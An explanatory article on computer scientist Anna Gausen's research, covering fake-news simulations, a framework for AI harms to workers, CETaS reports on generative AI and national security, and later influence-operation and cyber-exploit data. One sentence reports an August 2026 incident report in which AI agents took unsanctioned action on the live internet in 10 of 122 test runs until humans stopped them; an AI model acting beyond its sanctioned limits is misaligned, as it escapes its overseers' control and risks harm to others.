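# Anna Gausen: research career and work with the Alan Turing Institute's CETaS

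## Education and early research on misinformation and workplace AI

Anna Gausen is a computer scientist who studied how misinformation spreads on social media while at Imperial College London. She later worked on the security risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. She co-wrote all the papers discussed here.

- **2020:** she joined the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI as a doctoral student at Imperial.
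- **2021–2022:** she published two papers, with Wayne Luk and Ce Guo, that simulate how news spreads on Twitter.
- **2023:** she co-wrote a report on generative AI and national security while on a student placement at the Alan Turing Institute. In December she and two Microsoft researchers released a framework for identifying risks to workers.
- **2024:** she co-wrote a paper on when malicious use of AI becomes more dangerous, and another with Luk and Guo on social media algorithms.
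- **Since then:** her name has appeared among the contributors to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 and based in London, is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It houses the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre that informs UK security policy.

### Education

Gausen was a doctoral student in the 2020 cohort of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Safe and Trusted AI, according to the centre's *Anna Gausen presents research on fake news and agent-based modelling* (2021). Luk and Guo supervised her. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds much of British science, funds the centre.

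In her profile on the centre's website, Gausen describes herself as a PhD candidate at Imperial with a studentship at the Turing Institute. The profile is undated and lists no publications after 2022, so it is a poor guide to her current position. The funding statement in one of her 2024 papers lists the UKRI centre as the source of her studentship. Neither the centre's pages nor her papers give her first degree, her thesis title or a completion date for her doctorate.

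### Simulating a false story

Psychologists can test a warning about fake news on a few hundred volunteers, but it is harder to find out what happens when a platform shows the same warning to millions of people who talk to each other. Testing it on a live platform is also risky. In *Can We Stop Fake News?*, Gausen, Luk and Guo (2021) proposed testing it first on an agent-based model, which simulates many simple individuals following rules and lets the researcher observe the overall pattern.

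The individuals, or agents, represent Twitter users, and information travels along the links between them. Each agent is in one of four states. Susceptible users have not taken a side on a story, and nearly everyone starts in this state. Believers accept the story and try to convince others. Deniers reject it and try to convince others that it is false. Cured users no longer believe the story and have stopped sharing anything on the subject. The design borrows from models of epidemics, so believers are said to "infect" other users and deniers to "vaccinate" them.

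At every time step, each believer tries to infect each susceptible neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability, P_inf. The neighbour may instead become a denier, with probability P_deny. Each denier tries to vaccinate susceptible neighbours, with probability P_vacc, and to cure neighbours who believe, also with probability P_deny. Influential users have extra power to infect or vaccinate.

A network of five people illustrates the rules. Priya believes a false post, and her neighbours are Tom, Leila and Sam. In the first step, the computer draws a random number for each neighbour. Tom becomes a believer, Leila becomes a denier and Sam stays undecided. Sam also knows Tom, so in the second step he hears the story from two believers and accepts it. In the same step, Leila talks Priya out of it, and Priya, now cured, stops spreading it. In the third step, Sam and Leila each try to persuade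 Ruth, who knows them both, and Leila succeeds. The run ends with two believers, two deniers and one cured user. Different random draws could have left all five believing, so Gausen and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, with 10,000 agents, and averaged the results.

They adjusted the probabilities until the simulated curve matched a real story's curve as closely as possible. The data came from CoAID, a collection of 296,752 Twitter engagements with labelled COVID-19 news between May and November 2020. They used a fake story headlined "China stole Coronavirus from Canada and weaponized it into a Bioweapon" and a true explainer headlined "What is COVID-19?". For the fake story, the best fit had 4% of users believing at the start, a P_inf of 0.01 and a P_vacc of 0.1, so each attempt to vaccinate was ten times as likely to work as each attempt to infect.

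The model's typical error was 16% of the real curve's range for the fake story and 7% for the true one, both below the 20% limit the team had set. On an older set of 4,423 tweets about a rumour that Sarah Palin was divorcing, the error was 17%, compared with 20% for the earlier model they had built on. These tests are modest because the team measured the fit on the same data they had used to tune the model. A low error therefore shows that the model can reproduce a known curve, which is easier than forecasting the curve for a new story.

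### Three countermeasures

With the model in place, Gausen and colleagues changed one rule at a time.

Blocking removes a user from the conversation after three complaints, and a denier has a 0.1 probability of filing a complaint against someone sharing the story. Inoculation warns people about misinformation before they meet it, which lowers P_inf. The team used a figure from published experiments, in which general warnings cut the likelihood of believing misinformation by 6.5%. Accuracy flags prompt users to think about whether a post is true, which raises P_vacc. The figure for these flags came from an experiment in which such prompts improved the quality of shared posts by 4.8%.

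A change of a few per cent in one person's behaviour can have a larger effect across a network because it compounds, which experiments on isolated volunteers don't capture. In an example much simpler than the model, each new believer reaches ten new users and convinces each with probability 0.2. One believer then produces two, two produce four, and the fifth wave contains 32 new believers. If the probability falls by 6.5%, to 0.187, the fifth wave contains about 23, a fall of 29%.

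The table gives the change in the share of users spreading each story, compared with a run without any countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Fake story, average | Fake story, peak | True story, average | True story, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | −35.9% | −7.8% | −12.1% | −2.0% |
| Accuracy flags | −25.7% | −2.4% | −4.8% | +17.7% |
| Blocking users | −33.0% | +11.1% | −24.7% | −11.8% |

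All three measures reduced the average spread of the fake story. Inoculation reduced it most, though Gausen and colleagues thought its lead over blocking was too small to be sure of. The difference between the two was clearer for the true story. Blocking cut its average spread by a quarter, about twice as much as inoculation and five times as much as accuracy flags. The team therefore favoured the two behavioural measures, inoculation and accuracy flags, because they limited false news while suppressing accurate news less than blocking did.

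The results for the peaks are less consistent, and the paper includes little discussion of them. Blocking raised the fake story's peak by 11%, and accuracy flags raised the true story's peak by nearly 18%. Chance may explain some of this. The true-story run started with 0.5% of 10,000 users, or 50 people, so if the peak stayed near that level, nine extra users would account for the whole rise. The table doesn't include the margins of error needed to tell.

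The simulation cannot show that inoculation works on people, because it assumed the 6.5% and only modelled the effect across a network. The ranking of the measures also depends on settings the team chose. The team cited no experiment for the three complaints or the 0.1 chance of complaining, and a stricter or laxer rule might have changed blocking's rank. Gausen and colleagues wrote that such models help compare policies but do not give exact predictions. Among their own model's limits, they listed an unrealistic population size, too few datasets and the lack of formal verification.

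### What the newsfeed adds

In the 2021 model, a user's neighbours try to persuade the user directly. On a real platform, a recommender algorithm chooses what each user sees and in what order. Gausen, Luk and Guo added such an algorithm in their next paper, published in the ACM *Journal of Data and Information Quality*, and compared four ways of ordering a feed.

Chronological order puts the newest post on top. Popularity order favours posts that have already done well. Belief order favours posts from users whose views are closest to the reader's own, and random order serves as a baseline. Order matters because people read only the top of a feed. If Tom shared the false post some hours ago, Sam may never reach it in a chronological feed. A popularity feed could lift it back into view once enough others had shared it, and a belief feed would rank it highest for people already inclined to agree.

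The main finding is that algorithms that increase engagement (likes, shares and other activity) can produce polarisation and echo chambers, groups whose members mostly see views they already hold, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Paper by Anna Gausen on 'Using Agent-Based Modelling ...'* (2023). That summary does not give the effect on misinformation for each ordering rule. The evidence behind the comparison is also weaker than in the workshop paper, because the model's error was 25% of the range of the real data, above the 20% that the same team had treated as the limit in 2021.

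Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result, at least for popularity-driven ranking. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, they simulated a network of regular users, bots and influencers and found that this kind of ranking amplified misinformation. Their result also comes from a simulation, however, and two models can share the same mistaken assumptions about people.

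An experiment with about 1,500 people provides stronger evidence here because the researchers observed changes in belief, whereas in Gausen's models those changes follow from a rule. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the second stage, in which 1,000 people stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared random ranking, two kinds of engagement ranking, a "bridging" rule that favoured posts approved by both liberals and conservatives, and a rule designed to improve accuracy. Posts with high engagement more often led to polarised and less accurate beliefs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). The experiment is limited, though, because reading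 three posts is very different from scrolling for months.

The method has also changed. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced simple rule-following agents with ones that run on large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Although these agents could only post, repost and follow, familiar faults of real platforms still appeared.

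The journal paper had examined what would happen under each of the four orderings. Gausen, Guo and Luk next looked for the mixture of orderings that best explained what had happened on Twitter, now X, in *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, published in July 2024. They collected 50 tweets on each of three topics in February 2023, then used a search procedure to try different weights for the four orderings until the simulated retweets resembled the real ones.

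For the earthquake in Turkey, the best mixture was about 50% belief and 43% popularity. Belief also had about half the weight for a balloon incident. For the Brit Awards, random order had roughly half the weight, which may only mean that belief, popularity and recency did not explain that part of the pattern. Recency had little weight in all three cases. The new model fitted its data much better than the old one, with errors of 5% to 9%, but the researchers had no access to what users actually saw, so they had to simulate the feeds. They called the approach a proof of concept, too immature for auditing or regulation.

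Gausen's profile describes two other projects from these years. At Logically AI, a British company that tracks false content online, she worked on modelling disinformation, which is false content spread to deceive; misinformation is false content whatever the intent. She focused on adversarial "TTPs", a security term for an opponent's tactics, techniques and procedures. The 2021 model has no such opponent, because everyone in it who spreads the false story believes it. She also founded Accessible AI, a project to make AI easier for people to understand and criticise. The profile gives no dates or results for either project.

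### Risks to workers from AI that handles company knowledge

At Microsoft Research, Gausen again studied algorithms together with the people around them, this time in the workplace. In *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024) examined systems, such as search tools and chat assistants, that extract knowledge from an organisation's documents and present it to staff. They released the paper in December 2023 and published it in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

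Many earlier papers had listed harms to workers. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley wanted to connect each harm to the part of a system that causes it, so that designers would know what to change. Their framework has three layers. Consequences are four broad changes in an organisation: commodification, appropriation, concentration of power and marginalisation. Mechanisms are the specific things a system does that cause these changes. Risks are what workers stand to lose, grouped under value, power and wellbeing.

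Suppose an engineer writes a note on why a pump keeps failing. A colleague later asks the company's chat assistant about the pump, and the answer includes a paragraph from the note without the engineer's name. This is an example of "disturbed relationality", the paper's term for taking knowledge out of the setting in which someone produced it. It leads to commodification, in which the paragraph becomes an interchangeable good and who wrote it no longer matters. Appropriation can follow, because text without an author is easily mistaken for the system's own.

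The engineer first loses recognition for her expertise, which is a loss of value. She then loses power, because colleagues who would once have called her now ask the assistant. This leaves her with fewer ties at work, and her employer has less reason to meet her terms if it can get her knowledge without her. If this happens to many people, they may also find it harder to organise. Her wellbeing can also suffer, since she may feel cut off from work that used to mark her as the expert.

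Because the chain starts with a missing author's name, Gausen and colleagues recommend that a system keep the author and context attached to what it shows. They note that some authors would rather stay anonymous, so attribution needs consent or privacy controls. Attribution is harder with large language models, because a model trained on company documents and questioned directly does not retain a record of where its information came from. This favours designs in which the assistant looks up the original document and can point to it.

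Other mechanisms work through measurement. If a system measures expertise by counting the documents a person has written on a subject, workers have a reason to write more documents, whether or not anyone needs them. A tool that handles text well but graphs badly will make people who work with graphs less visible.

The framework is based on a literature review and two workshops with colleagues, who tried part of it on a real type of system. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley did not measure how often these harms occur, and they left testing the framework to future research. It covers only knowledge workers and systems that function as intended, so it excludes cases such as an assistant inventing an answer. Most of the workshop participants were highly educated and worked for the same large technology company as the three researchers, who acknowledged that this shaped their idea of what a worker is.

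## The Turing placement and the 2023 report on generative AI and security

In December 2023, the month Gausen and her Microsoft colleagues released their framework, CETaS published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a long report on what generative AI means for national security. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) believed it was the most comprehensive public study of the subject from the UK. Gausen is the last named of its five authors.

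Gausen worked on the 2023 report as a visiting student. Its author notes list her as a PhD candidate at Imperial, "currently placed at The Alan Turing Institute". *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024), published by her doctoral centre, Safe and Trusted AI, calls her an "enrichment student". An enrichment placement is a period a university doctoral student spends at the Institute, not a staff post. Neither source describes her as CETaS staff or gives the dates of her placement.

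Her co-authors came from security research, computing and mathematics. Ardi Janjeva was a research associate at CETaS who studied technology-enabled threats and the future of intelligence work. Alexander Harris was a senior research associate in the Turing's Defence and Security Programme, which supported the project, and worked on uses of data science and AI in security and defence. Sarah Mercer, a principal researcher in the same programme, studied how groups of AI agents behave and did engineering work for CETaS. Alexander Kasprzyk was an associate professor of mathematics at the University of Nottingham. He classifies Fano varieties, shapes that he calls the "atomic pieces" of geometry, and uses machine learning to look for patterns in them. The five did not state who wrote which part, so the conclusions can't be attributed to any one of them.

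### How the team worked

The team asked what social, political and security risks come with widespread use of generative AI, and what it would take, in technology and policy, to tell AI-made media from human-made media. It also asked at which stages of the AI supply chain safeguards would best prevent misuse, and what governments could do at home and internationally.

Between June and September 2023, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 50 people ("more than 50 experts" in the summary) from government, universities, industry and civil society. They chose the first participants for their expertise and found others through them. They also reviewed the literature, and in October CETaS held a closed workshop on large language models and terrorism, which informed the report's pages on radicalisation.

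Interviews like these are useful for finding out what worries well-informed people, but they don't measure well how large each danger is. Participants mentioned disinformation more often than any other risk, yet some warned that there was little solid data on the use of generative AI to sway the public. The interviews were also anonymous, so a reader knows only that a remark came from, say, a government representative on a certain day. The team itself acknowledged one limitation, which was that having no legal expert restricted its analysis of the law.

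Two case studies added hands-on evidence. In one, the researchers tried llm_osint, a free program in which a language model searches the web, generates follow-up questions and compiles a dossier on a person. Using it required no coding skill, and it recovered from some failed searches. It also gave an actor's Instagram following as between 2.6 million and 8.4 million, because it did not account for the lower figure being several years old. The researchers thought a human analyst would have checked the date.

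The other case study was a simulated village, Willowbrook. Its villagers ran on language models and made up their own daily activities and conversations, whereas Gausen's simulated Twitter users follow fixed probabilities. The villagers ate at sensible times and stayed in character, though they were rather too cheerful. But one did not recognise that it could not be at work in the library and at lunch in the café at the same time. Small ambiguities also grew. After one conversation, for example, one villager remembered planning breakfast and the other remembered eating it. The researchers concluded that such systems were, for now, better suited to assisting people than to directing anything.

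### The argument

Janjeva and colleagues started from the view that generative AI mostly amplifies existing dangers. Fraud is their clearest example. Fraudsters used to choose between sending many crude messages and writing a few careful ones. With a language model they can send many careful ones, so more people receive convincing scams. If this pattern holds generally, governments can strengthen their existing defences rather than treat every threat as unprecedented. The team was unsure, however, whether AI would enable kinds of cyberattack that even the best attackers had never thought of, and considered this the most serious long-term concern in cybersecurity.

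The researchers sorted the malicious uses into three categories borrowed from a 2018 report led by Miles Brundage. Political security covers disinformation, election interference and surveillance. Digital security covers cyberattacks, fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Physical security covers terrorism and help with weapons.

Across the categories, the team drew a more important distinction between harms that consist mostly of words and harms that need something more. A fraudulent email needs little beyond good grammar, so a language model can produce nearly all of it. Making a biological weapon takes specialised laboratory skill, and a chatbot's explanation gives an untrained person little of it. Radicalisation falls between the two. Interviewees stressed that it usually begins with a trusted human contact, but the researchers also described Jaswant Singh Chail, who exchanged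 more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion that encouraged him before he broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. A single case can't establish what he would have done without the companion.

Many interviewees were more worried about "improper AI adoption" than about malicious use. The report uses the term for organisations or individuals adopting AI where it is unsuitable, often for fear of being left behind. Its main historical example is the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 British postmasters faced prosecution over 14 years, chiefly on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Horizon was not AI, as the report acknowledges, but the case supports the narrower point that an institution may trust a computer system over its own people and cause severe harm without anyone intending it.

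The last premise is that the tools of 2023 were too unreliable for the highest-stakes security work. The researchers saw an imbalance between attack and defence. A propagandist can discard nine useless posts from a model and use the tenth, but an intelligence agency that acts on one false report may put someone in danger. They therefore saw language models as aids for summarising, searching and suggesting ideas. They cited advice from the chief data scientist of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, to treat a model as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work a senior colleague must check. The judgement on reliability applies to models such as GPT-4 and has aged quickly, but the imbalance remains because an error, however rare, does more harm to an agency than to a propagandist.

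### Recommendations

Several recommendations were for the AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced a month earlier and which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Janjeva and colleagues wanted it to test AI systems in their social setting. They also wanted a central register of the documents in which developers describe their models, so that any department could look up a system before using it.

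The team recommended that the security agencies use on-screen warnings about accuracy and look carefully at warrants. When certain warrants expire, an agency must delete the data it collected under them. This is simple for data in a database, but a language model trained on the data has no separate record to delete. The team suggested funding research into "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

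The team also proposed that the Electoral Commission and the regulator Ofcom write rules for political parties' use of generative AI, and that the Home Office commission research on terrorist uses and clarify the law on models trained on child abuse material. They favoured "red lines" around settings such as nuclear command, where AI should not take irreversible actions without human authorisation. Some interviewees disliked this idea because a line drawn today may be hard to defend later.

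The researchers preferred extending existing laws to writing new ones for AI, at least at first. They argued that Parliament moves slowly, so a new law might address shortcomings the technology no longer had. Their lack of legal expertise weakens this recommendation more than their others.

The team asked for autonomous agents, AI systems that plan and act with little human control, to have a human in the loop, a record of every action and decision, a written account of the worst the system could do, and warnings on its output. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and that vigilant humans had stopped the most serious attempts. This supports human checks, though a record that people read only afterwards cannot stop an action in progress.

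### Sociotechnical evaluation

Most safety tests in 2023 gave a model some questions and scored its answers. Janjeva and colleagues thought these tests were necessary but insufficient, because the same answer can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Two months earlier, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had offered an alternative, based on safety engineering, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Engineers once inspected each component of a system and concluded that the whole was safe if every component passed. That approach fails when people and software interact freely, because parts that all work as designed can still combine to cause an accident.

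Sociotechnical evaluation therefore means testing an AI system together with the people who use it and the society around it, as well as the model alone. Weidinger and colleagues divided the work into three layers:

- **Capability:** what the system and its technical parts do, including its outputs, training data and filters.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system, who they are, what they want from it and how it affects them.
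- **Systemic impact:** what the system does to the society, economy and natural environment around it, including effects that appear only when a great many people use it.

An AI assistant that suggests country walks could be tested in three ways. In a capability test, evaluators might ask it for 200 routes of known length, count the mistakes, and find that nearly all the answers are right. In an interaction test, they would watch real people use it. They might find that a father with a pushchair asks for an "easy" walk and ends up at a flight of steps, because the assistant took "easy" to mean short. Even after the developer fixes that, a systemic test covering the whole district over a summer might reveal another problem. The assistant has been giving thousands of visitors the same excellent advice, so the car park below one hill is full by nine and the path is wearing away. Tests of single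 answers would miss this because each answer was good.

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the boundaries between layers are gradual. A result in one layer can also suggest a problem in another. For example, if the assistant serves some groups of walkers worse than others, the benefits across the district will probably be uneven too.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. One likely reason is that companies publish evaluations when they launch a model, and those focus on what the model can do. Three-quarters of the evaluations covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Weidinger and colleagues said the collection was incomplete, and it left out methods that nobody had yet applied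 to generative AI. Some of the missing work on people and society may therefore have existed in other fields but not yet been adapted.

Janjeva and colleagues applied the layers to political disinformation and election interference and proposed 16 evaluation tasks. The table shows how they matched the tasks to four questions about the threat.

| Question | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
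|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system create the content? | Repeating old narratives and starting new ones | | |
| Will the targets believe it? | Credibility and personalisation | Persuasion and deception | Public trust in traditional media |
| Can operators make it at scale? | | Reliance on a human operator | Availability of models, feasibility of interference |
| How far does it reach? | | | Prevalence, flooding of public debate |

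A capability score doesn't measure, for example, how much a model relies on a human operator. Suppose two models write equally convincing posts, but one needs ten minutes of correction per post and the other needs one minute. Five operators working eight hours a day would produce 240 posts with the first model and 2,400 with the second. The bottom row of the table is close to Gausen's research, since her simulations followed a story across a whole network.

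The researchers left all 16 tasks to future work and gave no rule for combining the results. An evaluator might find that a model is very persuasive, that the country's voters trust their newspapers, and that its elections are rarely close, but would have no way to turn those three findings into a level of risk. The scheme is more useful as a checklist of what to examine than as a way to measure risk. Its three layers reappear in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label data for language models.

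### Making disinformation and spreading it

In the 2023 report, Janjeva and colleagues predicted that generative AI would change the production of disinformation far more than its distribution. A government interviewee told them that a state planning a campaign doesn't need generative AI, because the hard part is getting material in front of the right people. This was somewhat reassuring for defenders, since investigators often find campaigns by looking for suspicious links between accounts, and those links remain even if the text becomes flawless.

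Early evidence was consistent with this. In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described several influence operations it had disrupted, all of which mixed AI-generated content with other material. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI increased the volume of content and improved translation but did not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, provided a harder test. It describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they recruited local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published was those employees'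 own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they mainly used it for office work, writing reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 for impact.

This fits the prediction well. The campaign owed much of its reach to a front organisation and to people who believed in their jobs, neither of which a chatbot can generate. But an elaborate front does not guarantee an audience. In August 2026 OpenAI had described another Russian operation, built around a website of copied academic work, that seemed to have reached few people.

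The Iranian campaign fits the distinction less well. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used AI to write social media comments in bulk, which appeared to attract little attention, as Antoniuk reported. The 2023 team would have expected this combination of easy production and little reach. The invented journalists don't fit that pattern, because AI can help create a believable journalist, and once an editor accepts the article, the outlet distributes it to its own readers.

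In both cases, OpenAI can see what the operators do with its own models but not with anyone else's. Some of the evidence of success also comes from the operatives themselves, who said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. They were reporting to their bosses, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

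## The 2024 paper on when malicious use becomes more dangerous

The 2023 report gave evaluators a checklist of what to examine in an AI system, but it left open when a risk might start to grow quickly. Seven months later, Gausen and two of her co-authors returned to that question in *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer et al., 2024), a briefing paper CETaS published on 30 July 2024. They tried to forecast the changes that would make generative AI much more useful to criminals and terrorists.

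Tvesha Sippy joined Janjeva, Mercer and Gausen for this paper. The Turing's repository lists Gausen last of the four, but a citation in *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists her second. The order of names therefore doesn't show how much of the work she did.

### What counts as an inflection point

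In this paper, an inflection point is a change in technology, use or circumstances after which a risk grows much faster. CREST lists a technological breakthrough, a change in regulation and a new application as possible causes. This usage is closer to a kink in a graph than to the stricter mathematical meaning, which is the point where a curve starts bending the other way.

An inflection point differs from steady improvement and from a developer's capability threshold, the level of ability that a company decides in advance will trigger extra safeguards. Suppose a test of hacking skill runs from 0 to 100, and a developer has set its threshold at 60.

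| Year | Best model's score | Serious attacks using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 70 | 130 |
| 5 | 80 | 230 |
| 6 | 90 | 330 |

The score improves by ten points a year. A model reaches the threshold in year 3, but attacks keep rising by only ten a year. At the end of year 4, a criminal group begins renting out a simple tool that runs on existing models, and attacks then rise by 100 a year. The inflection point is the arrival of the tool, which nobody could have identified from the scores.

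An inflection point is an event that forecasters can misdate or miss altogether, whereas a company can set a threshold wherever it likes, including well ahead of any harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 report, focuses on identifying thresholds before large-scale harm occurs.

CREST describes the rise in risk as "non-linear", but a risk that doubles every year is also non-linear and has no particular turning point. For such a risk, the change to look for would be a shorter doubling time. Even so, the term "inflection point" has caught on in government, and AISI now tests whether AI has reached inflection points in criminal misuse.

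### From capability to threat

Earlier studies focused on how the technology was changing. Janjeva, Mercer, Sippy and Gausen added two other conditions: whether malicious actors are ready to adopt the technology, and whether wider circumstances favour them. The first resembles what officials already call a "threat", which the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent.

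A gang that makes a good living from stolen passwords has little reason to adopt a new AI model that can write harmful software, as long as the passwords still work. The gang would have to learn to use the model, check its output and trust it not to leave traces. The model's test score would be the same whether or not the gang adopted it, so evaluators also need to know about the gang to judge the danger.

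According to CREST, capability tests are valuable, but governments assessing AI also need intelligence about how malicious actors work, including their preferences and group dynamics. Neither developers, who know their models, nor the security services, who know the actors, can do the whole assessment alone. Capability tests made up 85.6% of the safety evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues had collected in 2023.

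Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) objected that many papers treat a model's success at a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. They wanted assessments to include how attackers adopt AI and how much damage would result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's path to causing some harm to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds certain rungs. The same model might complete the ladder for a skilled group but leave a beginner with a large gap in the middle.

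The four researchers based their forecasts on the views of government practitioners and published literature. Practitioners are a sensible source because people who adopt AI for crime rarely announce it, but outsiders can't easily check what officials say about these people. Because the forecasts rely on expert opinion, they are best read as informed guesses about what to watch for.

The team also looked for common barriers to malicious use. The 2023 report had already described one, the laboratory skill that a chatbot's explanation can't replace. Barriers matter to the forecast because an inflection point often occurs when one is removed. If a group lacks only an expert programmer, a model that can do the programmer's work will change the group's behaviour suddenly, even if that model is only slightly better than the last one.

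### Malicious code

In June 2024, a month before the paper appeared, Mercer and Watson (2024) judged in *Generative AI in Cyber Security* that the models of the time probably couldn't create malicious software without a person correcting their output. Specialists disagreed about what would come next. Some feared sophisticated new threats, while others thought models merely automated the assembly of malicious code already available online.

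The inflection points that the team anticipated all reduce the need for an expert to repair each malicious program. CREST lists AI systems that generate sophisticated malicious software autonomously, systems that cooperate in malicious teams, and systems that use advanced programming tools. The number of experts limits the number of attacks only while programs need this repair. After that, the limit is the cost of computing, which can change much faster than the supply of trained people.

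### Radicalisation

Extremists were already using generative AI for propaganda. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* describes how a media outlet of the Islamic State group used it to produce lifelike newsreaders in several languages, in the style of CNN and Al Jazeera. This gave the group a cheaper way to broadcast to a large audience, as it had always done.

The changes the 2024 team anticipated concern private conversation. More socially aware and persuasive models could become valuable for extremist messaging. Better retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer, could also become valuable because it would let extremists tailor an appeal to one person. The 2023 interviewees had said that radicalisation usually begins with a trusted human contact. A model that could play that part would remove a limit on recruitment, since a human recruiter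 can only talk to so many people in a day.

Preventing this is difficult because the same abilities have legitimate uses. CREST gives marketing and fundraising as examples. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make models more persuasive, and an evaluator could not determine from a test of persuasiveness alone whether charities or extremists would use that ability more.

### Weapon instruction and attack planning

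The team expected risk to rise if general models became better at adapting to a user's circumstances, if people connected them to narrow AI tools (systems built for one specialised task), or if the models became part of automated targeting systems. Each change would let a model do more than repeat general information.

Readiness to adopt matters especially in this domain. The Council of Europe has noted that many terrorist attacks in Europe use low-tech methods, although technology plays a key role in preparing, planning and publicising them. An attacker who can do great harm with simple methods may have no use for a sophisticated assistant. This is somewhat reassuring about typical attackers, but much less so about the rare group that wants an advanced weapon and has been held back by a lack of knowledge.

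Some circumstances could raise risk in all three domains. CREST mentions demographic change, people's overreliance on AI, and decentralised training, in which many separate computers train a model together. Decentralised training could let AI develop without central oversight. Overreliance works more slowly, as a generation that grows up with AI uses it for more things and loses some technical skill. That loss could also hinder criminals, because those who depend on a model may become less able to notice its mistakes.

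### The cyber forecast in 2026

Two years later, the paper can be partly tested on malicious code, the domain with the most data. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

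The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when tested on curl, which is heavily checked open-source software.

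This is strong evidence of a jump in capability, but it isn't yet an inflection point in risk, which would require attackers to use the capability. Epoch AI similarly concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 by VulnCheck, a security company, passed 100,000 on 13 November. A separate tally, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the new discoveries to researchers working with AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

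Even if that percentage stays the same, the number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 50,000 flaws, they exploit 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The figures for the first half of the year are more reassuring. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. The exploited share had fallen from the 1.9% that VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gave for a year earlier. Flaws found with AI were no more attractive to attackers than others, and Garrity could confirm exploitation of only 14 out of 1,061.

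Up to June, defenders had adopted AI on a large scale and the harm had grown only modestly. This fits the paper's claim that AI can become more capable without the threat growing as much. It doesn't prove that attackers were slow to adopt AI, though, because they had no access to Mythos Preview for most of that period, and restricting the model may have limited the harm.

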